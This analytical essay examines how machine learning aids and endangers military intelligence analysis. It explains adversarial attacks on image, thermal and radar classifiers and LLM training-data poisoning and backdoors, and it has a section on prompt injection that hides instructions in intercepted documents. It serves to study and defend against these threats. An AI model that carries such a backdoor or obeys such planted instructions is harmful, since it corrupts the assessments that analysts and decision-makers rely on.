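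An analyst can catch a made-up claim by opening the cited document, but omissions are much harder to detect. If a summary of 200 reports leaves out the one that contradicts the rest, the analyst would have to read all 200 to notice, and Heuer's work suggests that people rarely notice missing information. Machine translation has a similar problem. A rough translation lets someone who reads no Chinese choose which papers to send to a linguist, but if it makes an important paper look dull, the linguist never sees that paper.

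A first draft written by an LLM can save hours, but it also gives the analyst a conclusion before they have weighed the evidence, and Heuer found that early impressions are hard to change.

American agencies are adopting machine learning anyway. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that the agency "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). By May 2025, NGA was starting to train commercial models on its own past reports.

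Published measurements mostly concern routine work. Whitworth said that one text-processing tool had cut the time needed to process and prepare maritime safety broadcasts by about 65 per cent. The office that uses it sorts 1,100 automated messages a day, with 35 per cent fewer data-entry errors. These are good results, but a message about a broken lighthouse has a correct category that anyone can check. No comparable public measurement exists for assessments of what a foreign government intends to do.

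China's armed forces are working on similar tools. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) reviewed Chinese military articles, patents and purchasing records. She found it very likely that the military and its suppliers had adapted foreign and Chinese LLMs for intelligence work, including models from Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek. In December 2024, a state-owned institute applied to patent a method for training a military LLM on material from spies, intercepts and satellites so it could help with every stage of intelligence work.

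Developers say that the Chinese tools can speed up analysis and help with early warning, but Haver did not verify this and notes that sellers have reason to exaggerate. Some Chinese military researchers are more cautious. In June 2024 a group that had built its own model on Meta's Llama wrote that LLMs made things up too often for direct use on open-source intelligence. LLMs have improved a great deal since then. Haver also worries that if developers train a model to follow Communist Party ideology, or on analysis that already does, its analysis may reflect what the Party would like to be true, however capable the model is.

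### Confident in unfamiliar conditions

A model can be badly wrong without any opponent trying to deceive it. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* that the program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slanting angle. Its accuracy then fell to about 25 per cent on data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, but the program still reported 90 per cent confidence.

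An analyst who believed that number would expect about 10 mistakes in every 100 identifications and would get about 75. Simpson worried more about the program's confidence than its low accuracy, and blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test does not show which change lowered the accuracy. Simpson also gave no sample size. Air Force Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", which makes the test sound like a failure in combat.

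The Missouri researchers saw a milder version of the same effect. Their network trained only on Chinese sites was 98.2 per cent accurate on Chinese sites, while a network trained on far more examples from around the world was 96.8 per cent accurate on the worldwide set. They attributed the difference to Chinese sites looking more alike. Training a network for one country may therefore be a good idea, but it could do badly if that country started building its sites differently.

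A strategic warning model trained on data from years of peace may be least reliable when a state is preparing for a major war, and the model's confidence score may not reveal the problem.

### From searching to checking

Analysts who use machines to search have to spend more of their time checking the results. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99 per cent accuracy would still make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres. They warn of "error fatigue" among analysts who have to review so many mistakes.

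NGA's systems produce "millions" of detections a day. If the number were three million, and people checked each in the 1.2 seconds that the Missouri novices took, the work would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight hours each without a break. In practice, software has to discard most detections before anyone sees them, which raises again the problem of the site that all six searchers missed.

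Comparisons of speed often leave out the time needed to check the results. In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, human staff wrote three plans for attacking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, and AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. But ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* notes that not all of the AI's plans would have worked. If an officer needed five minutes to check each one, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff took to write their three.

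The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 showed what can happen when checking falls behind. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. They used the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and intercepts. According to Air Force Times, the system uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets. On the first day, a missile struck a primary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, by the count of UN and Iranian officials.

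The school had once been inside a naval compound, and people briefed on the early findings told CNN that the coordinates came from intelligence that nobody had updated. Former officials blamed people, not AI. They may be right, and it is not publicly clear whether software selected the school, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes ageing databases and underfunded human review alongside much faster targeting. A faster system also uses old data sooner and leaves people less time to notice that it is old.

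Analysts can also check some kinds of output much better than others. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues for keeping AI to narrow tasks in which operators have a good idea of what the answer should look like. Finding a ring of launch pads is such a task, since even a novice can check the result in about a second. But an analyst who wants to be sure that a summary of several thousand intercepts about another government's intentions left nothing out still has to read the intercepts.

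## How can an opponent make a machine misread images and sensor data?

An opponent who understands how classifiers work can deliberately cause the kind of error that the Air Force's target-recognition program made by accident. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misreads it. The opponent can alter either the image file or the object in front of the camera, such as a launcher. Altering the object is usually easier, because the opponent owns the launcher but would have to break into the other side's network to reach the file.

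### Why a classifier fails where a person does not

A classifier learns whatever statistical cues separate the categories in its training data, and these may not be the cues people use. If most of the launchers in the training photographs stand on concrete, a patch of concrete will raise the score for "launcher". *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports that a network for recognising targets in radar images relied more on the background than on the target. Such a network can do very well in tests if the test backgrounds resemble those in its training data.

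Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested a program that detects cars in aerial photographs. They edited patterned strips into the photographs, around the cars but not on them, so a person would still see a car with some odd strips beside it. The program's confidence that it had found a car fell by 86 per cent on average. Random strips lowered it by 21 per cent.

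Classifiers also fail because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds the results, and labels the image "launcher" if the total is positive. The image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. A photograph of a launcher gets a total of 2, which the classifier converts to a confidence of 88 per cent.

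Now an opponent darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0004, but 10,000 of them lower it by 4. The total is now −2 and the confidence is 12 per cent. A person would probably notice nothing, since each pixel's brightness changes by a fiftieth of the range from black to white. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.04.

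The textbook formula for this, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, is:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

- x is the original image, as a list of pixel values, and x' is the altered one.
- L is the loss, a number that is higher the more wrong the model's answer is.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list showing how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter.
- "sign" keeps only the direction of each entry in that list, as +1 or −1.
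- ε is the size of the change to each pixel, 0.02 in the example.

A neural network is much more complicated than a weighted sum, but over very small changes it behaves enough like one for the formula to work. An opponent with a copy of the model can calculate its gradient, which nobody can do for an analyst's brain.

### From the screen to the road

An opponent outside the laboratory rarely has a copy of the model and never controls every pixel. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on hiding cars from aerial cameras, treats real-world attacks as weaker than textbook ones, partly because the attacker can change only a small part of the image. The altered part also has to work after printing and across changes in weather, distance and camera angle.

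Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how much these demands weaken an attack. They designed patterns for the roofs of simulated vehicles, to fool a program that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. A pattern made for one image, with no limits on its colours, made the program miss 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the pattern. When a single pattern had to work on every vehicle and from every height, the figure was 6.5 per cent, and restricting the pattern to printable colours lowered the figure to 3 per cent. The pictures in some papers where a small sticker makes a whole vehicle vanish may therefore come from patterns made for a single image, which would fail once the view changed.

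The printable pattern's success depended heavily on the camera's height and angle. With the camera almost directly overhead, the pattern succeeded 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres but only 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. It never succeeded when the camera was more than 60 degrees from the vertical.

Shrestha and colleagues also compared their designs with ordinary objects of the same size, which many studies don't do. Against programs that draw a box around each vehicle, the mere presence of an object accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success. The design itself never added more than 2.6 percentage points.

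In a small physical test, they put printed patterns on two toy vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to the simulated heights. None of 21 attempts succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13 per cent. If the true rate were 12 per cent, roughly the rate in the simulation, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance of 21 failures in a row.

Woo and Lee had more success with real cars. They laid printed sheets on or around three cars and filmed them from about 40 metres up a building and from a drone at about 60 metres. The detector's confidence score fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of normal. Strips around the car had worked best on screen, but outdoors they did worse than a sheet on the roof, probably because small errors in placement and changes in viewpoint made them less effective.

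I read these results cautiously. The attackers knew everything about the detector, which was an old one. The outdoor results are all for designed sheets, so by the standard that Shrestha and colleagues set, some of the fall may come from covering most of a car's roof with paper. Older tests also disagreed. Du and colleagues reported in 2022 that patterns on and near real cars fooled an overhead detector, while Hartnett and colleagues found the attack much harder in practice than earlier work had suggested.

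All of this took place within about 60 metres of the camera. Each pixel in the simulated images covered about 6 centimetres of ground, compared with about 30 centimetres in the best commercial satellite images. A two-metre pattern would be about 36 pixels wide in the simulated images but fewer than seven in the satellite images, so most of its fine detail would be lost. Secret satellites are presumably sharper, but published tests give little reason to think a printed sheet would hide a missile launcher from one.

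### Heat and radar

Patterns designed to fool ordinary cameras work poorly on infrared cameras, which record heat, because ink does not change a surface's temperature. According to *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), early infrared attacks used light bulbs and heating films, which need power. Later attacks mostly use insulation.

The best recent results are for people, not vehicles. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, fixed squares of insulation inside a coat, in positions computed from a three-dimensional model of a clothed person. From a few metres away, a detector missed people in the coat 80 per cent of the time indoors and 77 per cent outdoors. It missed people in ordinary clothes 7 or 8 per cent of the time, and people in a coat with randomly placed squares about 25 per cent.

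Adding insulation beyond a certain point did not help, and fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect in the same group's earlier work. The coat therefore works mainly because the detector does not recognise its pattern as a person, and much less because it hides heat. It looks like an ordinary coat to the naked eye.

The effect weakened quickly beyond eight metres and in hot weather, when the squares warmed to nearly body temperature. The success rate outside simulation fell to between 19 and 50 per cent against several detectors that Zhu and colleagues had not used in the design. A second coat, designed against a group of detectors, reached 57 to 68 per cent. An opponent who doesn't know which model the other side uses can therefore still do fairly well by designing against many.

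A fixed pattern also suits only some conditions. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes a panel that can switch its pattern to suit the surroundings, using 24 cells that can change how much heat they give off without changing temperature. The panel is much too small to cover a launcher.

Radar matters most at night and through cloud. Satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from many points along the satellite's path into one detailed picture, can image a missile base in any weather. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated placing a few metal reflectors on and near a military vehicle. A classifier that had been 99.6 per cent accurate then misidentified the vehicle 69 per cent of the time on average. Random arrangements of the reflectors caused errors only 7 per cent of the time, so the effect depended on how the reflectors were arranged and not just on the bright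 spots they added.

If the attacker knew exactly where the radar would be, the figure rose to 99 per cent. But the simulation left out some effects, such as the vehicle blocking the radar's view of a reflector, and Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on imaging radar. The reflectors also have to be rearranged if the vehicle moves relative to them, which is awkward for a mobile launcher.

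None of this work transfers easily to the infrared satellites that detect launches, because a missile that fills only a few pixels leaves no room for a pattern. It is more relevant to the images of bases, vehicles and aircraft used in strategic warning.

### Decoys, nets and altered outlines

An opponent can also mislead a classifier without any mathematics. Decoys imitate the features of a real target, camouflage hides them, and paint or clutter can change a target's outline enough that it no longer matches the training examples.

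Decoys and camouflage have to work on every sensor the other side uses. A plywood launcher may look convincing in a photograph but is cold in infrared and faint on radar. Manufacturers now sell nets and coatings meant to work against cameras, infrared sensors and radar at once, as well as inflatable decoys with moving parts. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that nobody would mistake a plain inflatable F-35 for the real fighter. He thought a decoy now had to copy an aircraft's signature and its "pattern of life", meaning the fuel trucks, crews and traffic around it.

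In the July 2026 essay *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Corn, a former legal adviser to US Cyber Command, expects generative AI to produce false radar, heat and sound signatures that only other machines will examine, and to feed automated deception planners. He adds that if a false signature leads an enemy to bomb a place where there are only civilians, it is unclear when the deceiver shares legal responsibility, even if the deceiver could have foreseen the result.

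Russia has tried several of the simpler methods during its war with Ukraine. It painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels, one of its main bomber bases. It also blacked out large parts of some Black Sea warships, very likely to break up their outlines for missiles that compare sensor images with stored pictures. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* explains the theory behind the paint but qualifies it with "at least that's the idea".

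### The tyres on the bombers

In August 2023 a commercial satellite photographed a Tu-95 at Engels with car tyres covering its wings and part of its fuselage. The Tu-95 is one of the aircraft that would carry Russia's nuclear cruise missiles. By October 2024 the Tu-95s at Olenya, an Arctic base, had up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024), which cited The Barents Observer.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* argues that Russia put tyres on its aircraft to confuse missiles, although some observers thought the tyres were protection against small drones. Ukraine was receiving or developing missiles that recognise their targets from infrared pictures and are immune to radio jamming. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* suggests that tyres could also break up an aircraft's heat pattern.

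The main evidence is a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, at a public discussion in September 2024. Moore said that if someone puts tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone took this as official confirmation that Russia put tyres on its planes to confuse image recognition.

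That goes further than the quotation. Moore called it a "classic unclassified example" and was making a point about how software fails, not reporting intelligence about Russia, which is outside Central Command's region. His remark is decent evidence that tyres can confuse some programs, but weaker evidence of what the Russians intended. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that Russia has never explained the tyres.

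Nobody has published a measurement of whether the tyres made a missile or drone miss. Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers at Olenya in June 2025, and Ukraine's footage appeared to show tyres on some of the bombers. But the attack was a poor test of whether tyres can fool a machine, because by Ukraine's account people steered the drones by video for most of the flight, and a person can recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

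Moore's main concern was how quickly the software could be corrected. Users can label new pictures of aircraft with tyres on them and retrain the model, but if that takes six months, the opponent can switch to something else the next day. After retraining, the tyres could even help the model identify aircraft, since hardly anything except a valuable aircraft has tyres laid out along its wings. The owner could then put tyres on a dummy aircraft.

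### What the Chinese military writes and practises

China's People's Liberation Army trains to deceive machines. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, by Singer and Graham (2025), opens with an exercise at Zhurihe, a large training area in Inner Mongolia. The "Blue" side, which plays the enemy, fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting showed as artillery. Much of it was decoy guns and imitations of real units' signals. By firing, Blue revealed its positions, and the umpires ruled that it had lost more than half of its fire units.

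Chinese writers call this "counter-AI warfare" and divide it into attacks on data, on algorithms and on computing power. Attacks on data include changing how a vehicle looks to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and imitating the engine vibration of another type of vehicle. Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in the model, and attacks on computing power range from bombing data centres to flooding the enemy's computers with noise. Defense One traces these categories to a May 2025 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, independently found a call for "anti-AI warfare" strategies in a PLA Daily series from the same month.

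PLA Daily (2020) listed the fragility of AI algorithms in the face of "poisonous data" among the dangers of using AI in war, a weakness that would apply to China's own systems as much as to an enemy's. PLA Daily (2021) gave the Normandy landings as an example of deception. It said the Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft over Calais for every one they sent over Normandy, and dropped bombs in the same ratio. It predicted that such deception would spread from people to machines.

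Interest in these methods extends beyond China. In *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, a 2026 Taiwanese navy journal article about changes in Chinese wargaming, 張志威 recommends using data pollution and decoys against China's military AI.

China's skill at this is much harder to judge. At Zhurihe the decoys fooled Chinese sensors and Chinese software, and it is unclear from the account whether a person had looked at the targets before Blue fired. An American system might have done better or worse. Armies also tend to publicise exercises that support the lesson they want to teach.

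Other evidence suggests that the Chinese military is still experimenting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined the military's published requests for AI products and found that most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Morris and colleagues describe Chinese complaints about incompatible equipment and about officers who rely on intuition or depend too heavily on automated systems. PLA Daily has urged that simulations include deception so that officers practise overruling a machine that is wrong. This suggests that the Chinese military worries about being fooled as well as hoping to fool others.

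### Fooling a person, a machine or both

Most deceptions during and before the Cold War had to fool a person. Tyres and printed patterns may fool a machine even when a person can easily recognise the object. The most expensive deceptions, such as a decoy with the right shape, heat, radar echo and daily routine, are meant to fool both people and machines.

How well a trick against the machine alone works depends on who looks at the pictures:

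| What the opponent does | A person checks every picture | A person checks only what the software flags | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy that fools only the software | Person rejects it | Person rejects it | Decoy works |
| Real launcher hidden only from the software | Person finds it | Launcher stays hidden | Launcher stays hidden |
| Decoy that fools both | Decoy works | Decoy works | Decoy works |
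| Real launcher hidden from both | Launcher stays hidden | Launcher stays hidden | Launcher stays hidden |

The middle column is the usual arrangement in intelligence work. There, if a decoy fools only the software, the software flags it and an analyst who looks at it discovers the deception. But if an opponent hides a real launcher from the software, nothing is flagged and no analyst looks, just as nobody saw the missile site that the grouping program discarded in the Missouri experiment.

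Even decoys that people can recognise take time to rule out. If an opponent sets out 200, an analyst who can reject each at a glance, as the Missouri novices did with false missile sites, will finish in about four minutes. If each decoy needs five minutes of study, the analyst will need nearly 17 hours, which could be most of a crisis.

Checking also helps less when people cannot read the image. Lemeire and colleagues point out that radar images are hard for people to interpret, so users rely heavily on algorithms, and an attacker has less need to make the alteration look natural. An analyst who opens a radar image to check a classifier's answer may see only a cluster of bright dots and have little choice but to accept the label.

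Tricks that fool only the machine are most useful against weapons that choose their own targets in the last seconds of flight, because no person is there to look. They could also work in a command centre whose staff have the power to check a result but only a minute or two to do it.

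## How can an opponent corrupt the data and documents behind an assessment?

An opponent can tamper with what analysts and their software read about a launcher instead of disguising the launcher. It could poison the data a model learns from, so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. It could publish web pages for a trained model to find when it searches for an answer. Or it could forge the evidence itself, such as a satellite image or a letter, which can fool people as well as models.

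Poisoning is the hardest of these attacks to undo. An agency can block a website or discard a forged picture once it knows about them, but a poisoned model stays faulty until someone retrains it.

### Poisoning what a model learns

LLMs learn mostly from text copied from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of this text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or internal weights, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

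A hundred planted documents were not enough for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted text made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data.

The implanted behaviour was very simple. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random words, and the models learned to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. Anthropic describes this behaviour as "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

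There are good reasons to doubt that 250 documents could steer an intelligence assessment. An analyst would notice gibberish immediately. The trigger phrase also appeared almost nowhere else in the training text, so nothing contradicted the poisoned documents, whereas a false claim about the readiness of Russian submarines would have to compete with all the other training text on the subject. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

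The experiment with 250 documents does not show that an opponent could easily slant the AI tools that defence analysts use, although *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, a July 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, cites the 250 documents as a sign of this.

Two later studies did test whether a backdoor survives further training, with opposite results. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text used to train agents, which are models that carry out commands on a computer, and kept all later training clean. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93 per cent of the test prompts. The smallest did so on 13 per cent. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved normally, and they matched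 clean models on tests of ability. The dose was over 200 times larger than Souly's 250 documents, but the attack still worked occasionally at a two-hundredth of that dose.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted claims closer to opinions, such as that Boeing is better than Airbus. At the same 0.1 per cent dose, their largest model, before instruction training, favoured the company promoted in the planted text about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for a clean model. Ordinary instruction training reduced the gap from 19 points to less than 3.

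The trigger may explain the difference. Later training gives a model a lot of practice in answering ordinary questions, which could weaken a general preference, but it would not affect a rule about trigger text that never appears in that training. If that is right, a model that misbehaves when it sees a trigger is a more realistic worry than one that is always slightly biased toward Moscow. However, the largest model in Graf's study had only 1.3 billion parameters, so this conclusion is tentative.

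### False stories in a briefing

The experiment closest to intelligence work used no trigger. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people over fire offences of all kinds, and had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

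When asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings, a model trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, against 3 of 36 for a model trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 for one trained on neutral text. Briefings were the worst affected, and seven of nine contained the false story. Most of the questions had not mentioned arson, and the model often repeated the story even when it no longer reproduced the number.

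That resembles a slanted assessment fairly well, but the false posts made up 1.76 per cent of a short extra round of training, about 11,000 times the share that the 250 documents had in the largest model's training data. An opponent could hardly reach that share on the open web. It would be much easier in the small collection of reports that an agency uses to adapt a model it has bought, if the opponent could get access to them.

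Tian and Rizoiu also found that asking a model factual questions is a poor way to detect poisoning. They taught eight models false capital cities. The models preferred the false capital at least 96 per cent of the time when asked directly. But when a fixed procedure used their yes-or-no answers to choose among eight cities, it picked the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than with truthfully trained models. Some models that named the right capital when asked still gave answers that led the procedure to the wrong city. An agency could therefore find that a model's facts are correct and still get bad analysis from it.

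### Does planted text get into the training data?

Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random web page would end up in a training set. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, 72 per cent of those comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the survivors passed the quality filters, which gives an overall chance of about 0.13 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to place 250 documents. That would be a lot of work by hand, but a program could do it easily.

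For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched for real propaganda in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. It found about 40,000 English pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The researchers also gave an older Meta model the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word.

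DFRLab's conclusion that propaganda has already compromised training data seems too strong. A model that can reproduce an article when given its first sentence does not necessarily present the article's claims as true or repeat them unprompted, and the Meta model was trained before most of the Pravda pages existed. Each release of Common Crawl also holds about two billion pages. Other operations had less success. The Meta model could not reproduce anything from a Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Because of how a Chinese network built many of its pages, the archive saved them only as empty shells, but it did capture the network's press releases, and the model could reproduce one almost word for word.

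Developers can also filter their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European model, reports removing the Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions. Anthropic thinks that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model, but this is true only if the defender knows what to look for. Blocking a list of websites removes the Pravda material, but would probably miss 250 poisoned documents on unremarkable pages.

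### Planting pages for a model to find

An LLM that searches the web before answering can repeat a planted claim even if its training data was clean. Planting a claim on the web is probably easier than corrupting training data, since a page can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it.

The Pravda network is the best-studied example. It consisted of about 150 sites in early 2025 and mostly republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned a month earlier that the sites seemed aimed more at chatbots than at people. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, then tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers.

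That figure has not held up well. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, publishing too little of its method, and mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, counted any citation of a Russian state source and found only two links to Pravda sites. In July 2026, Demos, a British think tank, tested claims from one sanctioned outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, ran by far the largest audit, using 6,000 questions drawn from propaganda and ordinary news.

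| Audit | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots, on claims from the Pravda network | 33% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 416 answers from four chatbots | 5% supported the false claim; 8% cited a Pravda site |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 answers from four chatbots, in five languages | 18% cited a Russian state-attributed source |
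| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 answers from five models | About 17% supported or reinforced the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Nearly 90,000 answers from five models | Under 10% matched a Kremlin narrative |

The choice of questions explains much of the spread. Maristany de las Casas got Russian state sources in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions and 24 per cent of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, nearly all the links to Pravda sites came from questions about details that no reputable outlet had covered. Search specialists call such a gap in coverage a data void, and the model fills it with whatever sources exist.

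The low averages are reassuring for the general public, who rarely ask about obscure claims, but they probably understate the risk for intelligence analysts, whose job is to ask about a particular brigade, tunnel or shipment in a closed country. An opponent that controls most of the published information about its own missile bases would need far fewer than 150 websites to mislead them.

Analysts should also worry about the answers that Demos counted as neither support nor refutation. In 31 per cent of cases the model used the outlet's story without mentioning where it came from. An analyst can't discount a claim for coming from a sanctioned propaganda outlet if the summary doesn't name the outlet. If the model finds the same story on several sites, it may present them as separate sources that confirm each other, which is how the Germans treated Garbo's reports and the false radio traffic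 in 1944.

### Hidden instructions

A planted document can also contain instructions to the LLM reading it, an attack called prompt injection. The LLM receives its user's question and the documents it has found as one stream of text, and it has no completely reliable way to tell instructions from material it should only read. If a document includes an instruction to ignore other sources or to describe a build-up as routine, the model may follow it. A former leader of the CIA's digital transformation writes in The Cipher Brief that prompt injection is now widely recognised as the top risk for LLM applications.

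People who open the document may see nothing wrong. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing instructions for AI reviewers to praise the papers, hidden in white text or very small type.

The audits in the table measured how often models repeated claims, not how often they followed instructions, so they don't show how often prompt injection succeeds. No public case shows a state using prompt injection against an intelligence service's analysis. But the technique would suit that use, because agencies deliberately collect their opponents' documents and messages. A state that expected a rival to intercept its messages could put instructions for the rival's software in some of them.

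### Forged pictures, voices and documents

Forged letters about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger misled American intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. International inspectors recognized the forgeries soon after getting copies, partly because one letter bore the signature of a minister who had left office about a decade earlier. An LLM could help a forger avoid that sort of mistake, and image and voice generators have made other kinds of evidence easy to fake.

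Recent wars have supplied plenty of examples:

- **India and Pakistan, May 2025.** A fake video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. Several Indian news outlets repeated it before the investigative group Bellingcat found the original, a press conference from 2024. Days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister praised his air force in the Senate by quoting a front page of the Daily Telegraph that did not exist. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn exposed it.
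- **Israel and Iran, June 2025.** A picture of an Israeli F-35 supposedly shot down in the desert spread widely. BBC Verify pointed out that the bystanders were as big as the vehicles and that the sand showed no sign of a crash. A video of another "shot-down" F-35 came from a flight simulator and needed no AI at all.
- **The war with Iran, 2026.** The Tehran Times published what it called a satellite image of a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Researchers traced it to an older Google Earth picture of an American base in Bahrain, which someone had altered with AI. Parked cars stood in the same places in both.

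The victims were mostly the public and journalists, but they included the foreign minister of a nuclear-armed state, days after it had fought a war with another nuclear-armed state. There is no public evidence that a forgery of this kind has fooled a missile-warning centre or changed a formal intelligence assessment, though agencies would be unlikely to announce it if one had.

People exposed these fakes largely by finding the original or noticing an absurd detail. Automatic detectors are less dependable, because they are classifiers trained on the output of known generators and are less reliable on new kinds of fakes. When Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024, a standard measure of their performance was 45 to 50 per cent lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Generators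 have improved a lot since then.

Breaking Defense argues that the Pentagon's investments in detection, including a research programme called Semantic Forensics and a contract with the company Hive, address the easier half of the problem. A detector that flags fake images cannot find a bias in a model. The point is reasonable, but forged images have so far caused far more documented trouble than poisoned models.

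### What secrecy protects

Intelligence agencies are much harder to fool this way than newspapers. A picture from an agency's own satellite arrives over an encrypted link, so a forger would have to break into the link or the ground station. The agency can also photograph the place again. Its classified networks are cut off from the internet, so a model running on them cannot look up a Pravda page by itself.

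The protection has gaps because agencies get a lot of material from outside. They buy commercial satellite images, which more people handle, and read newspapers and social media, where forgeries first appear. Breaking Defense reports that the US government has pressed satellite companies to limit what they publish, and that several have complied. This may protect troops, but it also creates a data void, with fewer real images available to check a forged one against.

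Bought models are probably the largest security gap. A closed network keeps new propaganda out of a model but doesn't remove what the model learned before it was installed. If the model contains a backdoor, an opponent could activate it by planting a trigger in a message that is later intercepted or a file that is later captured. Buyers usually can't inspect the training data, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary ability tests would not reveal the problem. China's military faces the same difficulty with the foreign models it has adapted.

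### Should states poison each other's models?

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison the data behind Chinese and Russian military AI. Reconnaissance software might then misidentify American equipment, or its users might stop trusting it and go back to slower human methods. Conti thinks American law already allows this as covert action, if the president approves it and Congress is notified. Poisoning the data would take far fewer resources than defending against it, since the defender would have to check everything.

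Conti concedes several of the objections:

- Opponents could do the same, and the United States is especially exposed because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data.
- If a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner could blame the United States.
- The practice could damage trust in AI everywhere.

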